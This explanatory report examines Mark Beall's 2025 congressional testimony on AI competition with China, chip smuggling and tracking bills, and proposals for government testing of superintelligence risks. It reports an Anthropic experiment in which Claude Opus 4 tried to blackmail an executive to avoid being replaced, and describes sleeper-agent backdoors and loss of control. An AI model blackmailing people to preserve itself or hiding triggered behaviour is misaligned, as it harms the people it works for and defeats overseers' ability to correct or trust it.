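# Mark Beall's June 2025 testimony to Congress on superintelligence and competition with China

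## The hearing, the witness and the terms of the debate

On 25 June 2025 Mark Beall testified before a committee of the US House of Representatives at a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Beall is a former Pentagon official who directs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group. He told the committee that the United States is in two AI races, a familiar one with China for economic and military advantage and another toward artificial superintelligence, which people might be unable to control. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Beall proposed that the country keep its AI technology out of the Chinese military's hands, build and spread that technology faster, and prepare for superintelligence, including by talking to Beijing if necessary.

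The session lasted an hour and forty minutes, and Beall was one of three witnesses. Sixteen members attended, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

### The committee and its procedure

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) deals with American competition with China and its ruling party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.Res. 11*, which set up the committee in January 2023, gave it no authority to act on bills and limited it to investigating and submitting policy recommendations. In January 2025 the House renewed the committee for two more years. It also changed the committee's task from investigating China's economic, technological and security progress to recommending ways to counter the threats the CCP poses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee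 Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). The committee has up to 24 members, can hold public hearings and subpoena testimony and documents, and must deliver its findings and legislative proposals by 31 December 2026.

The committee Beall addressed could recommend his ideas but could not enact them. Its members can still introduce bills individually, which then go to other committees. The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, used his opening statement to promote his Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced AI chips. He and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, also announced a bill that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models.

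The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Rules of the Select Committee* requires witnesses to file a written statement at least two business days before a hearing, where practicable, and limits their spoken testimony to five minutes. Witnesses from outside government must also disclose related federal grants and foreign payments, and whether they hold office in any organisation with an interest in the subject. After the testimony, members take turns asking questions, generally for five minutes each. Members who run out of time can submit written questions within a week, and the chair adds the witnesses' replies to the hearing record. Two Democrats, Seth Moulton and Jill Tokuda, submitted written questions, but the transcript has no text under the heading for either set of answers.

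Because of this procedure, Beall's argument exists in two differing official versions. The written statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives is about half the length of what he said aloud. It includes the possibility of a treaty with China, which he did not raise in the spoken version, and leaves out his spoken request to Congress for a classified testing programme. A conference talk dated 31 May 2025 gives a third version.

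### Beall's career

Beall came to the subject through the Defense Department. He was the first AI policy director at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to his FAS biography, *Mark Beall, Jr*. The Pentagon opened the center in 2018 to speed up the military's use of AI, and Moolenaar credited Beall with helping to launch it. Beall told the committee that his sense of the Chinese challenge dated from 2018, when he watched Xi Jinping give a New Year's address with *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind him.

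He then moved to Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm that wrote reports and briefed officials on AI safety. Moolenaar introduced him as a co-founder, and VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* calls him the firm's co-founder and former chief executive. But VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* names two brothers, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, as the founders.

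All three men wrote the firm's best-known work, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which the State Department commissioned in late 2022 and Gladstone released in March 2024. It sets out a plan for reducing the danger that people would turn advanced AI into a weapon or lose control of it, and draws on conversations with more than 200 people in government, AI companies and research. As Claims Journal (2024) summarised the plan, the government would begin with interim safeguards, including export controls, and use the time gained to build up its capacity for oversight. It would then create a new regulatory agency for AI and finally extend the regime to other countries. The department did not adopt the report's views as its own, and the report carries a disclaimer making the authors responsible for its contents.

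Between that plan and his 2025 testimony, Beall substantially adapted his case to a new Congress and a new administration. He warned of the same two dangers and still relied on controlling technology exports. But in his opening statement he didn't ask for a regulatory agency, and he called for "deregulation and acceleration" in the commercial contest with China. He could consistently call for both deregulation and caution, since he wanted deregulation for adoption and construction and caution about superintelligence. All his proposals raise the question of whether a government can pursue both at once.

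### The AI Policy Network

At the time of the hearing, Beall was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, a non-profit that is allowed to lobby freely. Daniel Colson founded it, and also founded and runs the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation. In an appeal for 2026 funding, the institute lists Beall as its president.

The network wants bipartisan support for policies that prepare the country for superintelligence, according to a profile of its head of policy, Peter Wildeford, by MATS, an AI safety research programme. Wildeford earlier co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, one of the two organisations whose estimate of chip smuggling Beall cited to the committee.

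The network was new to federal lobbying. Its outside firm registered only ten weeks before the hearing, and Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) describes the issue in unusually direct terms for such a form, as "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". One of the firm's lobbyists on the account was Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The network's later filings are more specific. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 it listed the following among its targets:

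- the Chip Security Act;
- the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop China from using restricted chips through cloud services;
- the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems;
- money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with companies.

At the hearing, Beall endorsed the Chip Security Act when Moolenaar asked about it, and brought up the Remote Access Security Act himself. Government testing was one of his main requests. The network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter names seven lobbyists, including two former congressmen and former aides to Democratic leaders. Beall directs this work but is not among the seven.

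The network's total lobbying spending for 2025 is uncertain. Legis1 gives $349,000 for the first three quarters, with $264,000 spent by the network's own staff and $85,000 in fees to Skyline Capitol. Federal rules require organisations with in-house lobbyists to include payments to outside firms in their own reported expenses, so this sum may count Skyline's fees twice. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* puts Skyline's fees for the full year at $130,000. If the network's own fourth-quarter figure was close to the $124,000 it reported for the third, its total for the year was between about $390,000 and $520,000, depending on whether its own figures already include Skyline's fees.

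Either figure is small compared with other spending on AI lobbying. Anthropic, the AI company that sent another witness, spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2025 alone, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Lobbying firms as a whole earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

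### The other two witnesses

Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, spoke first. He mainly argued that the United States is in a long competition with China and needs offence as well as defence. Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, said Americans could fail in two ways: by letting their fears slow them down until China overtook them, or by carelessly continuing to let China take their innovations and data. He did not mention superintelligence in his statement.

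Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, held views closer to Beall's. Clark (2025) argued in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that America can win the race to build powerful AI but that winning is "necessary but not sufficient", because the technology also has to be safe. He expected such AI, which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, to be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for stronger export controls, more federal testing through CAISI and faster adoption of AI by government agencies. Anthropic had a commercial interest in faster adoption because it already supplied models to the intelligence agencies.

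Clark also gave the day's most concrete evidence that an AI system might act against the people in charge of it. Anthropic's researchers had placed their model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and given it emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, but that the experimental setting was extreme and nothing like this had yet been seen in the real world. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, and blackmail in a test is far from the catastrophe Beall described.

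### The terms, and the state of things in June 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Krishnamoorthi's definition at the hearing also required that it be able to act without human intervention. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable. Beall called it a theoretical technology that could arrive within several years and said it would be to people as people are to snails. He does not always distinguish the two, and his opening statement moves from the arrival of AGI to guardrails for superintelligence without marking the change. One reason is that he thinks the danger begins when an AGI-level system can carry out AI research and build its own successors, and on that view the step from AGI to ASI could be short. Someone who expects that step to take decades, or never to happen, has much less reason to see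 his proposals as urgent.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which people remain in charge and use the system to do harm. Beall warned of both, often in the same sentence, but they call for different remedies. For example, keeping a system away from the Chinese military does not help the Americans who built it to control it.

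Much of the hearing concerned compute, the chips and data centre capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and related technology to China and other countries, are meant to limit China's compute. They have an effect because China cannot yet make equivalent chips. Clark told the committee that China was "multiple years" behind the leading manufacturers. But chip controls do not stop anyone from downloading a finished model. When developers release open weights, they publish the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Beall and others at the hearing called this the open source issue.

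Both matters had become pressing in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Beall called the release a Sputnik moment. The committee had investigated DeepSeek that spring and concluded that it had built its system with chips from the American firm Nvidia. Moolenaar said that DeepSeek had also "distilled" American models, meaning that it had trained its own model on their outputs.

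Clark's figures suggest that the Americans are still ahead, but by a narrower gap than the word Sputnik implies. On some of its national security tests, Anthropic judged DeepSeek's R1 and the update released in May each to be about six months behind the American frontier at release. When Anthropic's testers asked the updated model to speed up the training of another AI model, it achieved a median improvement of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced engineer. It refused 4 of 24 questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. On the hardest part of one biological weapons test, though, R1 did better than the newest Claude models. These measurements come from a competitor of DeepSeek, and Clark argued that such tests should stay private so that developers cannot train for them, which also makes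 them hard for outsiders to check.

Congress was deciding whether to stop the states from regulating AI. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium in May as part of a large budget bill, and Moulton told his colleagues to expect votes on the bill at the end of that week. Supporters feared that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in competition with China, while opponents pointed out that no federal law existed to replace the state ones. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* records that the attempt in Congress failed and that President Trump later turned to an executive order instead.

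## Two races, and the measures for competing with China

Beall described two AI races, while most of the other speakers at the hearing treated AI as a single race with China. He called the commercial race, in which China is the opponent, "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". In his account, this race has no finish line, and a country gets ahead by building more, selling more and putting the technology to use sooner.

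Beall described the race toward superintelligence as "humanity against time", with no country as the opponent. The danger is that someone builds superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. He did not define victory, but his description implies that people win by having safeguards ready before such a system arrives.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, put the single-race view most plainly. He told the committee that the first country to reach ASI would probably be the superpower of the century, and he wanted the United States to pursue it with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. This view implies that speed is always good. Beall's view is that a country could reach ASI first and still lose, because a system nobody controls threatens its builders as much as anyone else. A policy that is right for the commercial race can therefore be wrong for the race to ASI.

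The two races are hard to separate, because Beall introduced both as races with China and said superintelligence would be especially dangerous if "a hostile Nation like the PRC" developed it. If it matters who develops it first, Americans have a reason to hurry in that race too. Beall handled the problem by proposing different measures for different dangers. "Protect" and "promote" deal mainly with China, while "prepare", which covers government testing and possible talks with Beijing, deals with superintelligence.

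### Smuggled chips

Under "protect", Beall complained that the Chinese military can "freely buy, steal, download, and weaponize American technology". His main evidence was an estimate of chip smuggling, which he attributed to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He said smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024.

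The Center for a New American Security's 2025 report is much less precise, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips and a median estimate of 140,000. Beall's figure is below the median, but the true total could be a tenth of what he said or several times as much. He called the figure an estimate in his opening statement, but when Moolenaar later asked him about smuggling, he stated as fact that over 100,000 chips had made their way to China.

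Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, long denied that its best products were reaching China illegally. But on 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips in them (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). He added that the supply chain is complicated because Nvidia sells chips to other companies that build them into computers.

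Huang also discussed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials are investigating. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he learned of the investigation in 2024, and Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, the month Beall testified. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang maintains that Nvidia follows the export rules. His admission confirms that smuggling happens but does not narrow the estimate of how much.

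### How the Chip Security Act would work

A July 2025 draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists three ways of checking where a chip is and lets the Commerce Department accept others:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has permission to keep the chips;
- periodic certifications by a company with American headquarters that it still has all its chips and controls them securely;
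- electronic "pings" between the chip and a trusted server at a known location.

The ping method works because no signal travels faster than light. A server sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to return a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 2,000 kilometres and the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. The method gives only a rough area, and it depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret. If the chip never replies, that shows only that something may be wrong.

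The bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, according to Legis1. A version dated 29 August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a year and limited the requirement to technology already feasible at the time of enactment.

Industry has disputed whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia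 announced that it would require some cloud customers abroad to install software that can track processors for government audits. It is now hard to argue that tracking can't be done, at least for customers who cooperate.

Nvidia also worried that the law would put back doors and kill switches into its products. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers in its publication *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read to require anything that hinders a chip's functioning. This reassures honest buyers but limits what the bill can achieve, because a chip diverted to Shenzhen would keep working. The government would learn of the diversion and could then prosecute the seller or refuse the next shipment.

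### Rented chips and the defence bill

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it by renting time on it through a cloud service, while the chip stays in the data centre. When Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Beall about the biggest threats from espionage and leaked models, he named this gap and asked Congress to close it with the Remote Access Security Act. He didn't answer the question about espionage, which is a notable omission because a spy who copied the weights of a leading American model would have the finished model, and neither chip tracking nor cloud rules would prevent that.

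A year later, customers could still rent chips that they could not legally buy, so in June 2026 Moolenaar and the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, which is much weaker than the ban Beall wanted.

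The Chip Security Act has advanced further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote and Legis1 reports a vote of 42 to 0, but neither records any opposition. By July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks' office, senators were expected to attach it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

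Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed. He backed the measures for the first time on the day of Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The package now has three parts, as set out by Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

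| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
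| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan |

The remote-access language in the AI Overwatch Act is now the most likely way to achieve what Beall sought from the Remote Access Security Act. None of this was law as of 4 December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar chip measure removed from that year's bill.

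Meanwhile the administration has loosened the controls by allowing Nvidia, case by case, to sell China the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell. The rules kept that chip out of China when Beall testified. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s there, Faisal reports, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. The smuggling that Beall emphasised is therefore only part of the problem he described, because the government can also license sales itself.

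### When a model is too dangerous to publish

Beall told Hinson that open weights would be "the really hard one". He asked at what level of capability it becomes unacceptable to publish a model that people could turn into a weapon. He argued that publication works against the chip controls because Chinese developers can run an American model on the chips they already have. He did not suggest where to set the limit, who should set it or how to enforce it.

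The argument is much weaker now than it was then, because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. A Chinese developer has little reason to download an American model that is worse than a Chinese one. If America banned publication, the Chinese models would still be online for anyone to use, including people who want to build weapons with them. A ban could also hurt the "promote" half of Beall's programme, since foreign companies looking for a free model would have fewer American ones to choose from.

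His remaining argument concerns models that American companies have not published. Their best closed models are still some months ahead of the Chinese ones, and a company that released the weights of one would give up that lead permanently, since nobody can recall a file once others have copied it. China can also benefit from American work in other ways, and Rosen (2026), in *Our AI Race with China*, attributes part of its recent progress to what he calls the plundering of American technology.

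### Building and selling faster

Beall's "promote" measures were broader and vaguer. He wanted to remove the bureaucratic barriers that keep AI from soldiers and intelligence officers, and he imagined a military "twice as lethal at half the cost". He did not say which barriers he meant or where the figures came from. He also wanted the United States to supply its "AI stack" of chips, data centres and models to friendly countries before they had to turn to a rival supplier.

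Beall called for deregulation, but he also saw some regulation as a way to protect growth. When Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about stopping the states from regulating AI, Beall called it a tough question. He said that thousands of state bills would slow American companies down but that the public wanted protection, so ideally Congress would set federal rules and override the state ones. He warned that a hands-off approach to nuclear power had perhaps led to an accident and then to an overreaction that left the country short of energy. The example fits only loosely, because the federal government already licensed and inspected reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

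Selling American AI abroad makes it harder to keep it from China, because somebody can divert exported chips and Chinese customers might rent time in foreign data centres. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked Beall whether it was risky to have computing power overseas. Beall thought it was "probably a good course of action in the near term", because energy shortages and regulation made it hard to build quickly at home. But he also wanted more capacity in the United States, and he did not want other countries to become AI superpowers with American chips. In a passage that the transcript misattributes to Johnson, Beall said it depends on who controls the data centre and the chips. He was more comfortable with a large American cloud company in charge than with a local owner.

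Clark was more cautious, telling Torres that the United States would want to develop its most powerful systems at home, "under the full U.S. security umbrella". Mahnken added that data centres are valuable enough to become targets wherever they are.

Beall thought the Chip Security Act could reconcile exports with control, and called such measures "absolutely instrumental" as the administration sent American technology around the world. The CAIS Action Fund makes the same argument at greater length. It says that without location checks, officials must choose between broad restrictions that push buyers toward Chinese suppliers and generous exports that make smuggling easier. This is persuasive for stolen or resold hardware, but a chip in Malaysia can report its location correctly while training a model for a company in Beijing, so Beall's export policy needs the rules on rented chips as much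 as the tracking.

### Whether the country can speed up and stay safe

The main objection to the programme is that the two races use the same inputs. Data centres that serve businesses and the armed forces can also train more powerful models, and customer revenue pays for the next generation. If the United States speeds up in the commercial race, it probably also brings superintelligence nearer and leaves less time to prepare for it.

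This objection doesn't apply to every part of "promote". An intelligence agency can adopt an existing model without anyone building a stronger one. Rapid construction of data centres is much harder to defend on those grounds. When Johnson suggested that safety and speed conflict, Clark gave a different answer, saying companies would compete on safety as carmakers do with airbags and seat belts, which made cars more attractive to buyers. That may be true of reliable products, but it doesn't address how soon a system beyond human control might arrive.

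Beall gave his own reply at the end of his answer to LaHood. He said that "the relative velocity of each country" matters as well as absolute speed. The United States can keep its lead by accelerating and slowing China down. The following invented numbers show what this would and would not achieve. They give the month in which each country first has an AI system that can build its own successors.

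| Invented scenario | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes pace | Month 36 | Month 48 | 12 months |
| United States speeds up | Month 30 | Month 48 | 18 months |
| China slows down | Month 36 | Month 54 | 18 months |

In both of the lower rows, the lead grows from 12 months to 18, so the United States could spend six months on safety work and still be a year ahead. If it gained those months by speeding up, it would pause at month 30 and continue at month 36, no later than if it had not sped up. Researchers would have a more capable system to study during the pause, which could be valuable, but they would have no more time overall. If the United States gained the months by slowing China, it could wait until month 42 to continue. Beall's reply is therefore a good argument for "protect" but a much weaker one for "promote".

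Nothing in Beall's testimony commits anyone to use the country's six-month lead over China for safety. Companies decide what to do with that lead, and one that paused for half a year could fall behind an American rival long before China caught up. Beall asked the government to measure the danger, but not to make companies stop if it found any.

The real lead is also smaller than the one in the example. Clark's tests showed DeepSeek about six months behind in 2025, and the gap is still only months. A country with a six-month lead would lose all of it by pausing for six months.

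## Preparing for superintelligence: government testing and talks with China

A country can use its lead for safety only if someone knows when an AI system has become dangerous. Beall told the committee that Congress urgently needed data on this and asked it to set up a classified testing programme. The programme would measure the risks of loss of control and of "weaponization", a term he preferred to "misuse".

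### What the tests would measure

Beall did not describe any tests, but AI companies already test for both weaponization and loss of control. To measure weaponization risk, testers ask a model for help with something like a biological weapon, and experts judge how useful and dangerous the answers are. To measure loss of control, testers put a model in a situation where it could gain by deceiving or disobeying people, as Anthropic did in its blackmail experiment.

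Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model that behaves well in the test may not behave well elsewhere. Clark told Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, that a developer can build a "sleeper agent" into a model. Such a model seems harmless until a trigger word or phrase sets off other behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check one outside model for this. A federal programme covering every leading model would need many scarce specialists.

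Beall gave no reason for keeping the programme classified. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee that September, Clark (2025) argued that classified computers would let officials test powerful models thoroughly without revealing their methods. Publishing the results could also be dangerous, since a detailed account of how a model helped to design a virus would help anyone who wanted to do the same. But as with Anthropic's private tests, outsiders, including the public on whose behalf Beall wanted lawmakers to choose, could not check the evidence.

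He also did not say which agency would run the programme, how it would get access to the models or what would happen after a bad result. The type of access matters because testers learn less from chatting with a model than from having its weights and retraining it to stop refusing requests. The consequences matter even more, because testing would inform Congress without making anyone safer if a company could still release a model that had helped testers design a virus.

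Clark wanted to build on CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the office test its models before and after release. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some testing should be mandatory, Clark said it was too early because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. He hoped they could do so within a year. Mandatory testing would have applied to Anthropic, so the company had an interest in the answer.

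These positions are compatible, because Congress could have put Beall's programme in CAISI, which already worked with intelligence and defence officials and which Clark wanted to have classified computers. CAISI's limited capacity was a bigger obstacle. Tokuda told the hearing that NIST faced a workforce cut of up to 20%, and in September 2025 Clark asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently and pay for more experts. CAISI's testing is still voluntary.

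### The testing bill and the Pentagon committee

Three months after the hearing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that specifies much of what Beall left open. It resembles his request, though his testimony may not have prompted it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would put a classified testing programme in the Department of Energy, covering any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would take 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, about a month to do that many.

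Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. A company that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill is much weaker on what happens after a bad test result. The ban on release applies only to companies that don't cooperate, so a company that cooperated could still release a model that failed every test. The department would report the risks to the company, recommend ways to contain them, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. Congress would then have to decide whether to impose any restrictions.

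The bill also defines loss of control far more broadly than Beall did. Its definition includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which could cover a chatbot that ignores a word limit. Unless testers counted such faults separately from attempts to evade shutdown, Congress would learn little from their figures about the danger Beall described.

Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in mid-September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They argued that recent break-ins by swarms of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

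Some newer proposals would let the government act on a bad result. Senate negotiators want it to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let officials shut down or restrict risky ones. The administration instead announced an executive order and an accord with the industry on 29 September 2026, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

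Congress has passed one law that deals directly with AGI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it. The committee must forecast how AI could develop toward AGI, study what adversaries are doing, and draft a policy for adopting and controlling such systems. The act does not define AGI, as Lawfare points out.

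The committee is a planning body and has no power to test companies' models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the law gives it no staff or budget and requires it to meet only once every three months. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, so it may meet only three or four times before then. They found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the department did not have to announce it. They also quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department with this view may well plan for AGI, but it is unlikely to do so as cautiously as Beall wanted.

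### The line at which the danger starts

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Beall what red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall said the danger starts with an AGI-level system that "could take control of its own destiny" and build its successors. This line applies to American systems as well as Chinese ones. He said the government had to get involved in testing at that point, but he did not say what the United States should do if China reached it.

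The reason for the line is that human researchers now limit how fast AI develops and can notice when something goes wrong. If an AI system did their work, it could produce a better system, which could produce the next one sooner, and people might lack the time or understanding to check each step. A fault could also pass from one system to the next. Clark made this point when he told Moran that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor.

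AI systems have come much closer to this line since the hearing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Leading a quarter of the work is very different from being able to do all of it. If this 26% used to take 26% of the total time and now took none, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic's percentage may not translate into time this neatly, but the calculation shows how much the remaining human work can limit the overall speedup. People at Anthropic can also still reject Claude's work and decide whether to train a new model.

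Beall's line concerns what a system *could* do, though, so human supervision doesn't show that a system is still short of it. A system might be able to build its successor before anyone allowed it to try. Testers would have to give it the necessary tools in an isolated environment and see how far it got without help. They would also have to test often, since a yearly test could have missed the entire rise from under 1% to 26%.

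The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would only partly cover this danger. It would require officials to report on whether AI systems can automate AI development. But its ban on deployment would not stop a company from using an untested model internally to build the next one, because the bill defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to a system.

### What Beall said to three audiences

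Beall's position on China and superintelligence differs between versions of his argument. The fullest version is *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a talk he gave at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. He told the audience of technologists that the United States had perhaps 1,000 days to prepare, a period that would end in early 2028. The table compares the talk with his written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, and his spoken testimony, taken from the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript.

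| Subject | Conference talk | Written statement | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology | Mostly AGI | Only superintelligence | Superintelligence, with some mentions of AGI |
| Can anyone win this race? | No, "only survived" | No, "only survived" | Not addressed |
| Agreement with China | A "grand bargain" and an AGI treaty | Perhaps a treaty, and openness to a narrow dialogue | A narrow dialogue if uncontrollable systems appear imminent |
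| Classified testing | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Nationalisation | An option to prepare | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alignment research | Funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In the talk, Beall based the case for a treaty on the technical claim that nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI systems that people can reliably steer. If that is true, the United States and China both have a reason to hold back. He also said that no treaty could bind a superintelligence that had already escaped, so the countries would have to agree beforehand.

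His call for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, follows from the same claim. He wanted shutdown mechanisms that a superhuman system could not override and better ways to see what happens inside a model. Both versions given to Congress leave out this call, which is a serious gap. Tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't make it safe, and a pause is much more useful if researchers have the money to work on alignment during it.

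Beall raised nationalisation because he worried that AGI could concentrate enough power to threaten the constitutional order. In that case, he said, a government-led project open to allies might become necessary. He presented this as a last resort that people on his own "libertarian side of the aisle" would hate to consider. Nationalisation is also among the options that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require officials to develop in case superintelligence seemed likely.

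The most important change from Beall's written statement to his spoken testimony concerns when to talk to China. In the written statement, he set no condition for starting a dialogue, only for concluding a deal, which would need "appropriate verification measures". In the spoken testimony, he kept the verification condition and added that very powerful and uncontrollable systems should first appear imminent. The testing programme could provide that warning, so the spoken proposals fit together. But the delay is risky because rivals need time to agree on what to limit and how to check it, and they would probably be too late if they began only when the danger was imminent.

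### Norms, verification and Mahnken's doubts

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI and asked the witnesses which norms it should contain. Beall named three areas where the United States needs to know what it wants but did not propose a rule for any of them.

- **Strategic stability.** AI could invent new missiles or missile defences quickly enough to upset the military balance. For example, a country that believed it could stop a retaliatory strike might be more willing to attack.
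- **Lethal autonomy.** Beall cited a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but as Basumallik and colleagues explain, it allows a weapon to operate by itself once a person has assessed the situation and decided to use it.
- **Superintelligence.** Beall described what the technology might be but not what an agreement should forbid.

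An agreement on superintelligence would be especially hard to verify. In the talk, Beall said that nuclear weapons require enrichment facilities and leave radiological traces, while AGI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of sites around the world already have. Inspectors could look for large data centres and count their chips, but estimates of how many chips have been smuggled vary widely, so they might miss many. They also could not tell from a count what the chips were being used for. The same data centre could be used to answer customers' questions one day and run automated AI research the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to software and records that companies and armed forces guard closely.

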